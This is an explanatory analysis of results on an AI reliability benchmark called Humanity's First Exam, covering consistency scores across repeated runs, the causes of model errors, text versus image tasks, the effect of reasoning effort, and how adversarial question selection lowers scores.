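| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 7.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on one try, 9.7 points on pass^4 for single questions, and 29.4 points on family pass^4. Multiplication accounts for the last and largest increase, since the baselines calculated by multiplying the single-question scores are 31.0 points apart. Opus refused to answer in 1.6% of its runs, and refusals count as failures. If its refusals and the few other runs without an answer counted as correct, its family score would be 67.4%.

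People would probably not score 100% either. If their mistakes on the seeds were independent and the variants were equally hard, an accuracy of 90.8% would give a 68% chance of getting all four questions right and a 21% chance of getting all 16 answers right. Many of their errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter, so someone with time to check might do better. Kelly and colleagues did not measure a family score for people, so the exam cannot show that the models are less reliable than people on such questions.

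### Causes of the failures

For the top 12 models, family pass^4 is only 1.9 to 7.8 points above the independence baseline. Gemini 4 Carbon's family score is 80.5%, and its baseline is 77.4%. If missing skills caused most of its failures, the score would be much closer to 93.8%, its pass^4 for single questions. For each of the 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had only one question with a failed run.

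Failures can still be consistent across runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 differ by only 0.4 points, so it seldom gets a question right on one run and wrong on another. Its scores imply that it failed about 11 questions in all six runs, which would account for about 66 of its 73 wrong answers. It therefore resembles model A. Smaller models are more like model B. GPT-6 Luna, for example, scores 85.4% on pass@4 and 60.9% on pass^4. Averaged over the 18 models, about half the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

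Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of capability, since nearly every family has at least one right answer among 16 runs. This is a lenient standard, which GPT-6.2 Astra meets in every family even though it never solved about 11 of the questions. The model evidently has the general skill, but something about those questions makes it fail.

Different models often fail the same question, which also suggests that the questions themselves contribute to the failures. In families where at least three models failed, the question failed most often accounted for 61% of the failed runs on average. This share would have been 43% if each model's failures had fallen on a random question in the family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three questions had 11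 wrong answers in total.

As with the paraphrases that Thomas and Thomas flagged, such a question may be unusually hard or may have a wrong answer key. The spatial variant had passed the manual audit. Claude Fable 5.2 also reviewed failed answers from all the models and judged only about 3% of them possibly correct. Wrong answer keys therefore cannot explain most failures, but they could matter for the best models, because one family is worth 0.7 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall amounts to only about ten families.

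### Text, images and reasoning effort

Much of the exam tests vision, so its overall scores are a poor guide to how well models handle text. Kelly and colleagues report the difference between text-only and image families for five models, which is enough to calculate both scores:

| Model | Family pass^4, text only | Family pass^4, with images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97% | 89% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 95% | 50% |
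| GPT-6.1 Terra | 83% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 68% | 23% |

GPT-6.1 Terra scored 76.4% on the whole exam and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 68.9%, but Hydrogen did better on text by about 12 points. The nine models with the best overall scores got between 83% and 97% on text. There are only 57 text families, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 97% is the equivalent of about two families short of a perfect score. That is too few to rank the best models reliably.

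Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes after reading one failed response per model and question. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause in 84% of cases and put the share of visual errors at 72%.

Some of the other errors look like shortcuts. In 8% of wrong runs, the model answered the familiar version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. Models also made mistakes carrying out simple text procedures in 132 cases, 111 of them from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result and then stated a different one.

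More reasoning before answering helped much more on symbolic and text tasks than on image tasks. The table gives family pass^4 at low effort and at the highest effort tested. The mathematical and symbolic tasks are mostly text.

| Model | All tasks | Mathematical and symbolic | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 74.3% → 92.4% | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1% → 80.5% | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
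| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.1% → 63.0% | 72.8% → 75.2% | 51.9% → 51.5% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 70.2% → 68.9% | 85.5% → 93.3% | 62.1% → 47.9% |

GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.9% of single questions in at least one of four runs (pass@4) at both effort settings, but the share it solved in all four (pass^4) rose from 90.7% to 97.5% with higher effort. More reasoning mainly made the model consistent on questions it already solved in some runs, which suggests that the extra steps catch careless slips. They are less useful when the model has misread the picture. Across the 18 models, higher effort raised family scores by an average of 28.5 points on following strict instructions and 1.9 points on counting objects.

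The benefit of reasoning may also depend on difficulty. Thomas and Thomas found that reasoning had no systematic effect on sensitivity to rewording for their easier theorems, but on a harder set, the two reasoning models were the least sensitive of the nine models.

### What selection does to the scores

Every question had to make a panel model fail, so the exam cannot measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. This kind of selection can lower scores greatly. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed the examples that were easy for one model from four data sets, and repeated this with 18 different models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Rankings changed with the choice of filtering model,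 and almost every model ranked lower when its own pretrained version was used for filtering. The filter also tended to keep examples on which human annotators disagreed. This is a risk with any data that people or programs select for model errors, including ANLI.

The filter in Humanity's First Exam was milder. It kept a variant if at least one of 28 runs failed (four by each of seven models). If every model failed a variant 5% of the time, independently, the variant would have a 76% chance of being kept. The filter therefore mostly removed questions that the seven models always solved, although the questions were also written with the aim of making models fail. Human disagreement does not seem to explain the results either. The models' family scores averaged 64.0% on the 86 families whose seed all four people had solved, and 66.8% on the other 50.

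None of the 18 models in the main results was on the panel, and 16 of them were released after question writing ended. This matters for comparing them because being on the panel can lower a model's score. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that when a benchmark keeps the questions that few panel members solve, counting a member's own answers in the selection can never raise its score, provided those same answers are scored. In simulated panels of eight models on programming tasks, members lost about 4 points this way. They still lost 1.2 points when Li scored them on a prompt format that was not used in the selection.

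The newer models had no vote in selecting the questions, so their scores are not lowered by their own votes, and their failures show that the questions are also hard for models outside the panel. But questions that one model gets wrong are often hard for its successors too, so the newer models still score lower than they would on an unselected set of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues also point out that the newer models do about equally well on seeds and variants. This is little evidence about the effect of selection, because seeds and variants were both included only if a panel model failed them.

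The later releases also make progress harder to estimate. GPT-5.5, a panel member, scored 84.5% on one try and 51.7% on family pass^4, far below GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of that difference may be because GPT-5.5's own failures helped select the questions.

The selection was also not entirely neutral between companies. The seven-model panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. In Li's experiments, when one line of models made up half the panel, the models from that line that were not on it lost about 0.7 points relative to other models. A loss of that size on each question could become two or three points over a family of four questions, which is small beside the 29.4-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. However, Li studied a different selection rule, and outputs from some of the 18 models influenced the audit and the choice of which variants to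 drop.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google launched the exam with a three-week public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still defeat leading models. If a later edition uses those tasks, today's models will be in the same position as GPT-5.5 here, and their scores will fall even if the models have not changed.
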